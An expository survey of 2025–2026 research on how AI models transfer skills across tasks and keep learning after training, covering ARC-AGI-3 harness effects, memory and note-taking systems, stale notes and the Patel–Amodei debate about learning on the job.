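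The files could save Astra many actions. In one game of tic-tac-toe without files, it used 367 of its 1,100 permitted actions before it managed to keep hold of a ring. With files from earlier practice at the same game, it had one after 38 actions.

For 12 target tasks, the researchers also tried files from a related task and from a mismatched one. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit.

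| Target task | Related source | Mismatched source | No files | Related files | Mismatched files | Same-task files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert tubes | Plug in a charger | Classify objects | 4 | 60 | 4 | 36 |
| Fill a pen holder | Fill an egg holder | Pour liquid into a cup | 15 | 2 | 17 | 5 |
| Swap T-shapes | Swap blocks | Stack blocks | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Mean of all 12 | | | 7.35 | 21.53 | 26.00 | 31.78 |

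The related task raised the score for inserting tubes from 4 to 60, while the mismatched task left it at 4, so relatedness accounts for all 56 points of the gain. The pen holder shows negative transfer. Practice filling an egg holder lowered its score by 13 points, though it looks like excellent preparation, and even files from practice with the pen holder itself lowered the score by 10.

On average, the related files added 14.18 points and the mismatched files 18.65. The mismatched files led only because of one task, the T-shapes. Without it, the related files would lead by about 23.5 to 19.3, so the averages don't show that relatedness does harm. Astra never scored a point at swapping blocks under any condition, so the files from that task may have contained little that worked. Li and colleagues also used only five arrangements for most comparisons, including this one, so a single lucky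 run could move a task's score by 20 points.

The mismatched files were still somewhat related to the task because they came from the same robot arm. Li and colleagues suggest that general habits carried over from them, such as moving in short steps and checking that the gripper still holds the object. Files that didn't involve robots, such as bookkeeping files, would have been a stricter control. The experiment is good evidence of transfer between robot tasks, but it shows that people can't reliably predict transfer from how similar two tasks look.

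A model could also apply useful lessons that it had failed to find itself. Across all 42 tasks, the weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 3.17% of the time without files, 2.50% with files it had written itself, and 12.03% with Astra's files.

### New rules in small worlds

Robot tasks resemble one another in too many ways to count, but in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) built puzzles in which they could control exactly what was new. Each puzzle is a six-by-six grid in which every row and column must contain each of the numbers 1 to 6 once. Each puzzle also has two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. One rule bans equal numbers a chess knight's move apart. Another makes row 6 a copy of row 1 with 3 added to each number, wrapping around from 6 to 1.

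Three versions of a small network were trained on 500 combinations of rules. One received a coded description of the extra rules, another received two solved puzzles that obeyed them, and the third had only the numbers already in the grid. The table gives the share of puzzles each version solved completely.

| What was new in the test | No rule information | Coded description | Two solved puzzles |
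|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| The combination of rules | 65.4% | 98.5% | 95.4% |
| A pairing of rules never used together | 63.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% |
| A rule whose parts had appeared together in other rules | 56.7% | 79.0% | 90.8% |
| A rule with parts that had never appeared together | 52.1% | 34.6% | 65.0% |

The bottom row is surprising because the network scored 17.5 points lower with a correct description of the rules than with no description. Gangloff and Hůla suspect that the network came to depend on the description, which was always there in training, and so never learned to work out rules from the grid. When they blanked out the description in half of the training examples, the score on these unfamiliar rules rose to 58.8%.

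As in the two-hop experiments, knowing the parts separately wasn't enough. The network had only about 1.1 million weights and no language, so we can't use its scores to predict how GPT-6 Astra would do. But its scores fell from nearly perfect to worse than uninformed guessing as the problems became more novel, so anyone who says a model "generalises to new problems" should specify how new they are.

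### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning and found that most that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other subjects. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. One copy learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions, and another learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer.

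The rewarded copy and the imitator both improved at mathematics. On a coding test, the rewarded copy rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, while the imitator fell to 21.9%. On an instruction-following test, the rewarded copy stayed at about 70%, while the imitator fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a Transferability Index, which is the average proportional gain on other tests divided by the average proportional gain in mathematics, times 100. The rewarded copy had an index of 79.6 for other reasoning tests. This overstates how much of the benefit carried over, because proportional gains exaggerate any improvement from a low start. On one planning test, the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a gain of 511%. Without that test, the index would be about 15.

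The low starting score was probably misleading too. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the same model scored 54.3% on the planning test before reinforcement learning on mathematics and 66.1% after it. The earlier researchers may have seen a model learn to present its answers properly, which a control with unrelated training would have revealed.

Cheng and colleagues gave the same 48,000 mathematics problems to Qwen and to Google's Gemma, again with rewards for correct answers.

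| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 14.0% | 25.2% | 17.4% | 21.8% |
| Coding | 29.4% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| Science questions | 42.2% | 46.4% | 36.7% | 32.5% |
| Using software tools | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| Following instructions | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

The same training made Qwen better at science and worse with tools, and did the reverse to Gemma. To explain this, Cheng and colleagues treat each answer as two steps, choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. They argue that rewards mostly change the choice. In a simplified version of their mathematics, with one kind of training problem, the rule is

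new chance of a strategy ∝ old chance × (factor by which training changed its chance)^c

where c measures how closely the new problem resembles the training problems. Suppose training makes a model twice as likely to use algebra, and a third as likely to try every possibility in turn. On a scheduling problem with c = 1, the model used to choose algebra 30% of the time and trying everything 70% of the time. The new weights are 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and 0.7 × ⅓ ≈ 0.23, so it now chooses algebra 72% of the time. If algebra solves the problem, the training has helped a great deal. If only trying everything works, the model's success rate drops from 70% to 28%, even though it has forgotten nothing about how to do it.

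Some evidence supports this account. Across 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 afterwards. However, about one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the untrained model. The untrained model might have been able to use those strategies but rarely did so, or training might have created them.

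Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, came closer to a proper control. They trained copies of a small Qwen model by the same method on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems, then tested every copy on the same 3,100 reasoning puzzles. The untrained model got 56.0% right. Training on coding raised this by 2.9 points, on mathematics by 6.3 and on games by 7.4, so the largest gain was more than twice the smallest. Games led mathematics by so little that another round of training could reverse their order. The changes in scores on harder mathematics and on real software problems were inconclusive.

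Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports that training a model to pick the best of several mathematics answers helped it pick the best code, but training it to pick code helped little with mathematics. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that mathematical training improved results on other mathematics tests but did not readily improve them on code or science, and that the largest models got worse at a logic puzzle.

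Transfer is more consistent between similar tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a large open model on 1,700 programming tasks, and its scores rose on all six outside programming tests. On one set of 20 projects, each long enough to take the model hours, it completed five after training, up from one before. Mehta and colleagues compared its work before and after training and concluded that it had learned to finish jobs by meeting every requirement, testing against the request and leaving working features intact. Their employer, Surge AI, supplied the training tasks, so it has an interest in the result. They also mention earlier work on transfer between less similar tasks, in which training on office tasks with no programming raised a score on real software problems from 20.5% to 26.3%.

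These experiments refute the claim that neural networks can't transfer skill between subjects, but they give little reason to expect that a model trained on mathematics will also improve at medicine. Most of the experiments used models far smaller than the best ones, and outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on the best models because they can't retrain them.

### Unfamiliar problems

Testers give the best models problems that the models are unlikely to have seen before. The best-known are the ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. A task in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two people without special training solved each task. Chollet and colleagues reported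 in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games. The player has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan how to reach it, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with the number people need. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test in March, when people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the record rose from 7.8% to 30.2% in July. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%.

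ARC scores don't measure transfer directly, because nobody has a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra without the relevant earlier learning to compare it with. A high score could come from broad knowledge, fast learning within the game or practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers had increasingly trained models on material aimed at the earlier tests. An improvement from under 1% to 100% in eight months could be explained by some developers doing so again or by models becoming much better at exploring. Gangloff and Hůla add that the original ARC puzzles use human visual conventions, such as treating touching squares of one colour as an object, which a model may know from its training data.

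The results for cheaper models suggest that skill at one ARC test carries over poorly to the next. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games that models have to explore. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% on the same two tests.

### One model, two scores

The 100% came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

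A setup, or harness, is the software around a model. It determines which tools the model can use and what the model remembers between requests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations so that they fit in the context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the previous version of Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, for $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapted one, for $19,000.

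OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning retained and its context compressed.

Both setups use the same weights, so the gap of about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the model losing what it had worked out earlier in the same game, not from a difference in what carried over from training. A person who had to forget their reasoning after every few moves, and could keep only a notepad, would also play badly, even if they were good at applying what they had learned elsewhere.

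So the lower scores on the standard setup understate how well these models handle unfamiliar games. The 100% score shows that the model can learn a new game when it keeps its reasoning, but not that playing one game prepares it for the next. To test that, ARC Prize could let one copy play ten games and keep its reasoning or notes, then compare its performance on an eleventh game with that of a copy that hasn't played any. As a control, a third copy could first spend the same effort on crosswords.

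Some people consider the adapted setup cheating. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out setups built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every user, if testers report them and the cost. That seems right, since a model can't play without some setup, and a customer would use the better one. The choice still affects the ranking. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup but trails it in ARC Prize's table, where its 97.72% presumably also comes from an adapted setup.

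### Learning a new video game

On 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. This is evidence against Patel's claim that people still master unfamiliar video games faster than AI does. According to ARC Prize, the model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them.

But these are small puzzle games that don't require quick reflexes, and the number of actions doesn't measure how much thinking goes into each one. Larger games are harder. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tried several models on Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and descends through nine floors. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged at most 15.8% of the maximum reward. GPT-6 Astra got 51.4% in a single attempt, with software that organised its memory and gave it advice for each floor. The researchers didn't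 report how people do under the same conditions.

Patel's claim is most plausible for a long, newly released commercial game, which neither test covers. A direct test would be to give people and models such a game on the day of its release, without a guide, and count the hours of play each needs to finish it.

### How well people transfer

People can apply what they know to very different situations. *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shanahan and Mitchell, 2022) describes an experiment in which children and AI agents had to get a ball down from a tall pillar in a virtual world by pushing a box into the pillar. Among children aged six to ten, 42% succeeded, although their short introduction to the game hadn't shown an object on a pillar. None of the agents succeeded. Shanahan and Mitchell attribute the children's success to abstraction, the ability to form a concept in one setting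 and apply it in a very different one. They acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the children had spent years pushing and handling real objects, while the agents' only experience was in a simple virtual arena.

Psychologists who look for far transfer from a particular course of learning often find little. In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) observed that a century of research had produced no agreement on whether far transfer happens, partly because researchers meant different things by "far". A lesson may have to carry over to another subject, another place or a date months later, and Barnett and Ceci proposed recording each kind of distance separately.

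Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined studies of whether chess, music lessons or memory training improve children's general abilities and school results. The average effects were small to moderate, but they were smaller in better-designed studies, especially those in which the comparison group also did a new activity. Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer rarely occurs. AI experiments may also overstate transfer if they don't compare the trained model with a copy trained on something unrelated.

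Another experiment, discussed in Gick and Holyoak's *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), tests whether people connect one task with another. Students are asked how a doctor can destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to do so would also harm the healthy tissue on the way. The answer is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Roughly 10% of students find it unaided. The figure rises to about 30% if they have just read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads, and to about 75% if the experimenter also mentions that the story might help. Many of the students could use the story to solve the problem, but didn't connect the two until they got a hint.

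Requiring AI to reliably carry skill into "a totally new domain", as Hassabis put it, would hold it to a standard most people can't meet. Learning chess doesn't seem to make children much better at arithmetic, so it would be odd to disqualify a model because learning mathematics didn't improve its use of software tools. Hassabis's own example is easier, since he was moving from many board games to another.

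Someone who thinks AI still lacks transfer could object that Sala and Gobet studied short courses of training, whereas an adult who meets a new task draws on a lifetime of experience. That is fair, but the same distinction applies to models. Reinforcement learning on one subject is like a chess course, and it also produces patchy transfer. A model's original training is more like a lifetime of experience, because it gives the model something to draw on in almost any subject. Comparing people and models with that broader background requires tasks that are new to both, and on the small games of ARC-AGI-3 the best models now match or beat the typical person. People may still need far less experience to reach that point, but a machine could lack that data efficiency and still transfer what it knows as widely as they do.

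## Measuring learning after training ends

Testers measure continual learning much as they measure transfer. They give a system a series of tasks and compare it with an identical copy that starts each task fresh.

### Designing the test

The tasks must have something in common that the model doesn't already know. One test in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of product reviews that has cryptic column names and lists prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for some other goods. The system answers 40 questions and scores higher the fewer exploratory queries it needs, so remembering these quirks improves its score. Halfway through, the testers rename tables and reformat columns, and the system has to notice that some of its knowledge is out of date.

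*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared controlled series of tasks, which guaranteed that earlier solutions, evidence or working methods would be useful later, with ordinary series, which did not. The controlled series showed more clearly which memory designs were good at picking up reusable knowledge. On the ordinary series, memory often brought little benefit and could even do harm. So if a system gains nothing from a series of unrelated tasks, there may have been nothing to carry over.

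Suppose an agent learns to process invoices, then expense claims, then payroll, and after each stage testers try it on new examples of all three. A single score can't describe the results.

| The agent has learned | Invoices | Expenses | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Invoices | 80 | 35 | 10 |
| Invoices and expenses | 60 | 85 | 25 |
| All three | 50 | 80 | 75 |

The table gives three separate measures:

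- **Gaining new skill** is the rise in a task's score while the agent is learning it: 60 points for invoices, 50 for expenses and 50 for payroll.
- **Keeping old skill** is the final score minus the score just after learning. The agent lost 30 points on invoices and 5 on expenses.
- **Generalising** is transfer from earlier tasks to one the agent hasn't practised yet. Expenses went from 20 to 35 and payroll from 10 to 25, a gain of 15 points each.

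The final average is 68. Another agent could reach the same average with final scores of 85, 85 and 35 if it forgot nothing but learned little about payroll.

Average scores can hide a failure to learn in real experiments too. In *Can an Agent Rethink What It Knows?* (2026), a system had to learn that some facts had changed while remembering the rest. After eight update steps, one version got 566 of 576 unchanged facts right but only 12 of 192 changed ones, for an overall accuracy of 75%. After 32 steps, it got 190 of the 192 changed facts right.

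### Changing the weights

One family of methods keeps training the network and tries to limit the damage to old skills.

**Replay** mixes old examples into the new training material, so that the training program corrects any damage as it happens. But if the network rehearses each old task as much as it practises the new one, the hundredth task takes 100 times as much training as the first, and the whole series takes 5,050 units of training instead of 100. Rehearsing a small sample takes less training but protects less. Replay also requires storing the old data, which privacy rules may forbid. UMass Amherst's *The Brain's Memory Abilities Inspire AI Experts* describes a brain-inspired method by Gido van de Ven, Hava Siegelmann and Andreas Tolias that avoids the storage problem by having the network generate its own rehearsal material.

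**Penalties** discourage changes to the weights that old tasks depend on. After each task, the program estimates the importance of every weight from how strongly a small change would affect the network's answers. It then trains on the next task to minimise

error on the new task + λ × the sum, over all weights, of importance × (change in the weight)²

where λ sets the strength of the protection. A weight with importance 1 can move ten times as far as a weight with importance 100 for the same penalty. DeepMind's system that learned ten Atari games in sequence worked this way. The method needs no old data, but after enough tasks nearly every weight matters to something, and the network has little freedom left to learn.

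**Add-on modules** keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of extra ones for each task. An engineer might add two thin grids, with 64,000 weights in total, to a grid of 4,000 × 4,000 weights, or 16 million. Training a new module doesn't overwrite the old ones, but the right module has to be chosen for each job, and what the invoice module learns doesn't help with payroll. *Agent-Dice* (2026) tries to recover what the tasks share by fusing their updates and amplifying what those updates have in common. It reports good results on agents that operate screens and software tools.

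**Continual backpropagation**, from Sutton's group, is mainly meant for networks that learn new tasks more and more slowly after very long training, as many of their units stop responding or duplicate one another. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes. It occasionally resets a tiny fraction of the least useful units to random weights, then exempts them from further resets for a while so that they have time to become useful. This takes little computation and keeps the network able to learn. But a unit that matters only for a task that hasn't come up lately may get a low estimate, and resetting it would cause forgetting.

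Mistakes are also hard to undo with all four methods. The survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change to the weights leaves no record of which fact it overwrote or how to restore that fact.

### Saving notes

The other family freezes the weights and stores experience as text or programs. *CLIN* (2023), an early example, kept notes on simulated science tasks such as growing a plant. On repeated attempts at the same task, it beat Reflexion, an earlier note-taking agent, by 23 points. Its notes also raised its first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points.

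Systems differ in what they save. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) describes several. Reflexion saves written reflections on earlier attempts, Voyager keeps a library of programs that worked, and MemGPT lets the model move facts between its context and an outside store. A skill is more useful than a log because it applies to cases the agent hasn't met. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) turns logs into skills as follows:

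1. A program saves a record of each job, including the failures.
2. Between periods of work, it groups similar records.
3. A model writes a general procedure from a few records in each group. It replaces details such as names with blanks and states when the procedure applies.
4. A separate check, in a fresh context, compares the procedure with those records.
5. The program stores the procedure with links to all the records in its group, so that later experience can revise it.

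The model rereads its notes each time it uses them, so the user pays for them repeatedly. A new note doesn't erase an old one, but both take up limited space in the context, and a lesson from one kind of task can hurt performance on another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on code repair with 27 series of tasks. An agent that retrieved skills only from the same family of tasks scored 0.063 higher than one with a single shared memory. It scored 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory, so the agent with shared memory did slightly worse than the one that never updated.

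Rewriting can also damage notes. *AtomMem* (2026) found that rewriting a stored fact only when new information contradicted it gave better answers on every measure than rewriting it whenever related information arrived, and led to 301 rewrites instead of 959. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a model repeatedly kept, merged or added entries in a list of puzzle strategies. Ding and colleagues report that memories a model keeps condensing in this way become more useful at first but can end up worse than no memory.

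### How much experience helped in 2026

Asawa and colleagues tested note-taking and other context-based systems on six kinds of work, from software engineering to poker. They ran each system with and without its accumulated experience and calculated

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, out of a maximum of 1, its gain is 25% of the possible improvement. The best system's gain was about 25%.

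| Memory method | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, which condenses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves facts | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Whole history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
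| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat ACE and the notepads, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the full history for the same price. Keeping the full history also becomes impossible once it no longer fits in the context window.

They also divided the gain into two parts. The gain on the first problem after a change in the environment measures how well a system reuses old knowledge, and the gain on later problems measures how well it adapts. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on those first problems. Nearly all its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions, so it learned each situation but carried little to the next.

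Research tasks give a similar result. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of three to five machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. After a quarter of the time, agents that kept their files and history from earlier problems led copies that started without them by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Experience mostly helped the agents produce a first working solution sooner.

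In one series, Qin and colleagues replaced the saved history with short cards of lessons, taken either from earlier tasks in the series or from an unrelated series. For two of the models, the unrelated cards improved final results about as much as the relevant ones. As in the robot experiments, some of the benefit came from something more general than the lessons' content.

Memory can do harm when tasks don't build on one another. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had agents do up to 40 ordinary office and programming tasks in one session. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same as when they started each task afresh, but DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points on average. All three worked less on each task, producing 20–60% less text. One agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, then kept reusing it without checking whether there were more. Scripts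 with such fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked they had everything.

When Froger and colleagues let the programming sessions keep up to 900,000 tokens of history, all three models did worse than with a window of 200,000, and DeepSeek fell 15.1 points below its score on separate tasks. They had more success training a smaller model on office tasks within long sessions, rewarding it both for each task and for the tasks that followed. On programming, which this training hadn't covered, the model scored 6.0 points lower in one session than on separate tasks, compared with 21.9 points lower for a copy trained on the same kind of office tasks one at a time. Using its own history well is therefore partly a skill that a model can learn in its weights, even if the history itself stays outside them.

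Newer models also learn more from their own notes. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has models play an obscure board game with 21 objectives. A model plays eight practice games and then two that count, relying mainly on its notes to remember details. Epoch compares its best score with that of a copy that plays only the last two. In July 2026, practice made no measurable difference or lowered the score, and outside auditors complained that the models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice in one setting, and other leading models achieved two or three more. The models improved without any change to their weights during play, though extending the series to 18 games had added little in earlier tests.

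### When the facts change

An outdated note in an agent's memory can be worse than no note. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that learned which tool to use for each kind of task, then changed the correct tool without telling the agents. They ran the set of 160 tasks 50 times. The table shows the success rates after the change for an agent without memory, one that only added to its memory, and one that withdrew notes once new results contradicted them.

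| Test | No memory | Only adds notes | Withdraws contradicted notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | 30.9% | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Real data files | 29.8% | 20.3% | 95.0% |
| User preferences | 83.7% | 13.8% | 87.2% |

Zhou and colleagues also give a condition under which memory does harm. If an agent retrieves an outdated note half the time and follows it 80% of those times, it makes the wrong choice on 40% of tasks for that reason alone. Its other notes would have to raise its success rate by more than 40 percentage points to make up for this. Replacing each old note with the latest one didn't help in the tool tests, because the agent saved only successes and kept failing with the old tool, so it had no newer note to save.

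The third agent counted how often results agreed or disagreed with each note. A note with ten successes would need 25 failures before its overall record fell below the threshold for removal. The system therefore also checked recent results, which reveal a sudden change much sooner.

These agents were simple programs that followed fixed rules, so the 21% doesn't predict how a language model would do. A language model might detect that two notes conflict and use the newer one. Zhou and colleagues tested a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, separately on updated facts. It answered 58.3% of questions correctly when all the old facts stayed in memory and 89.0% when new facts replaced them. Outdated notes therefore hurt the language model too, but the test didn't include a condition without memory, so it doesn't show that the model would have done better with none. On questions that required several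 facts, accuracy was only 4% even using the memory with withdrawals.

An agent that corrects a fact in its memory may still keep conclusions it drew from the old version. If a firm moves its year end from June to December, an agent might update the date but keep its note to book the auditors for July. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), accuracy on 462 questions was 90.7% when the outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6% when the researchers removed it. The damage can be much greater when agents act on their notes instead of only answering questions. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) gives misdirected payments and deleted files as examples. An agent can check each note against the world before using it, but checking takes time and money that memory was supposed to save.

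### Deleting and undoing

Researchers have paid far more attention to storing memories than to removing bad ones. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory or closely related topics. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieval and 200 with writing, but only 66 with forgetting and 27 with rollback (undoing a change and its effects). None of the 435 reported how well a system recovered after its memory became corrupted, or what resources recovery took. The survey doesn't cover every relevant work, but Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and deletion, so the true share of such work is unlikely to be much higher.

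This gap makes deletion unreliable. When a user asks an agent to forget something, the agent may erase the original entry but leave summaries and search indexes made from it, so it can still retrieve the information. Ding and colleagues go further and say that learning counts as a net benefit only if the system can find and reverse the update that later caused a problem. That requirement is sensible for an agent that makes payments, but it is too strict as a test of learning, because a person can improve at a job without being able to trace or undo a bad habit.

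### Sutton and Javed's case

Sutton objects to the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual and a system that stops learning is the exception. On Sequoia Capital's podcast page, he estimates that large language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed think most of what is missing is the ability to learn from one's own experience. According to their "big world hypothesis", the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations will always need updating. They therefore reject synthetic training data as "a big mistake" and want to build a trillion-weight network that keeps learning on 20 watts.

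The results on changing facts support the big world hypothesis, because an agent could not have learned from any amount of training that a customer would change banks the following week.

Their claim that forgetting is curable has less support. They base it on the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which mainly keeps a network able to learn. In *The Cell Must Go On*, Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues tested that algorithm and two similar ones in Agar.io, a game that never resets, in which a cell grows by eating others. None did well, but the researchers used standard settings and wanted to show how hard the game was, so a tuned version might do better.

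Preventing catastrophic forgetting would also solve only part of the problem. Agents that save every note word for word don't forget this way, but they still retrieve the wrong lesson, rely on outdated facts and reuse faulty scripts. A network that never lost anything would need a way to discard facts that are no longer true.

We can't check the estimate of a quarter, because nobody has a scale to measure it on. The modest gains from experience could mean that today's systems learn badly, as Sutton and Javed would expect, or that a capable model doesn't need much experience for short tasks. In the research experiment, for example, the two models that did best from a fresh start got slightly worse final results with experience. We can't distinguish between these explanations with short series of tasks. Even *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which covers 89 occupations, has only five tasks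 in each of its 120 series, whereas an employee learns over months.

A direct test would give three versions of the same model the same months of work and equal computing power. One version would update its weights, one would keep notes, and one would do both. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that changes the weights, but they have invited other researchers to add some.

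## Deciding whether workarounds can replace learning on the job

A workaround makes up for a missing ability by using a different method. For example, an AI system might save notes instead of changing its weights. Whether a workaround is good enough depends on the work, and much of the dispute has been about a single job, editing Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

In June 2025 Patel wrote an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) about the hundred hours or more he had spent building small AI tools for his show. He had asked models to tidy transcripts, pick clips worth posting and help him write essays. These are short tasks with text going in and text coming out, and he rated the models five out of ten. He still hired people to do them, for three reasons:

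1. Workers are valuable mainly because they improve. They build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies with practice. Patel thinks this matters more than raw intelligence.
2. Models don't improve in this way. Four paragraphs into an essay, after he has rewritten their bad suggestions, they start making good ones. By the next session they have lost this feel for his style.
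3. Written instructions can't make up for the loss, because nobody can put everything a worker learns into words.

Patel's example is learning the saxophone. A student tries to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. However good the notes become, no student will play well on the first attempt. Patel concluded that models couldn't work as real employees, and that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

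### Whether learning is what holds models back

Ryan Greenblatt, whose two-hop tests came up earlier, replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that something other than learning on the job limits models on most useful tasks. He said models at the time couldn't match a software engineer who had three hours, which is too short for much learning on the job, because they got confused or were bad at working independently. Greenblatt accepted that learning might be the limit for Patel's own tasks, but thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve those.

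Dario Amodei made a similar point about programming on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code, and that customers rarely complained that the model hadn't spent a year at their company. Patel answered that programming is a special case because the codebase serves as a memory outside the model, and that few other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his view. He argued that if a model can read in one sitting what a new engineer needs six months to absorb, it has done in its context what people call learning on the job.

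Patel reminded Amodei, who sells these models, of a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. The study tested older models. Amodei and Patel agree about the codebase more than they seem to. The workaround succeeds in programming because programmers have already written down most of what a newcomer has to learn. Whether it succeeds in other fields depends largely on whether people there have done the same.

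### Giving the model more to read

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls Patel's difficulty a systems problem, not a learning problem, because he knows of nobody who has collected all the relevant context of their job in a form that a model can easily read. By GPT-5 Pro's estimate, everything on Interconnects would come to only 500,000 tokens, which would fit in the context of existing models, but Lambert had never tried giving it to one. He also rejects the comparison with people, saying that AI developers are "no longer trying to build the bird" but are trying to turn the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737. He expected better management of personal context in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. He agreed that without such features, the models of the time were hopeless at continual learning.

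Amodei also puts some of his hope in longer contexts. He describes learning within the context as a weaker and shorter-lived version of human learning on the job, and says a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. But Patel's test is six months, or about 125 working days. Someone who takes in 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would take in 15 million words in that time, or about 20 million tokens. Amodei thinks only engineering problems stand in the way of contexts that long. When Patel said that models get worse as their contexts fill up, Amodei suggested that developers had trained them on shorter contexts than they were now serving.

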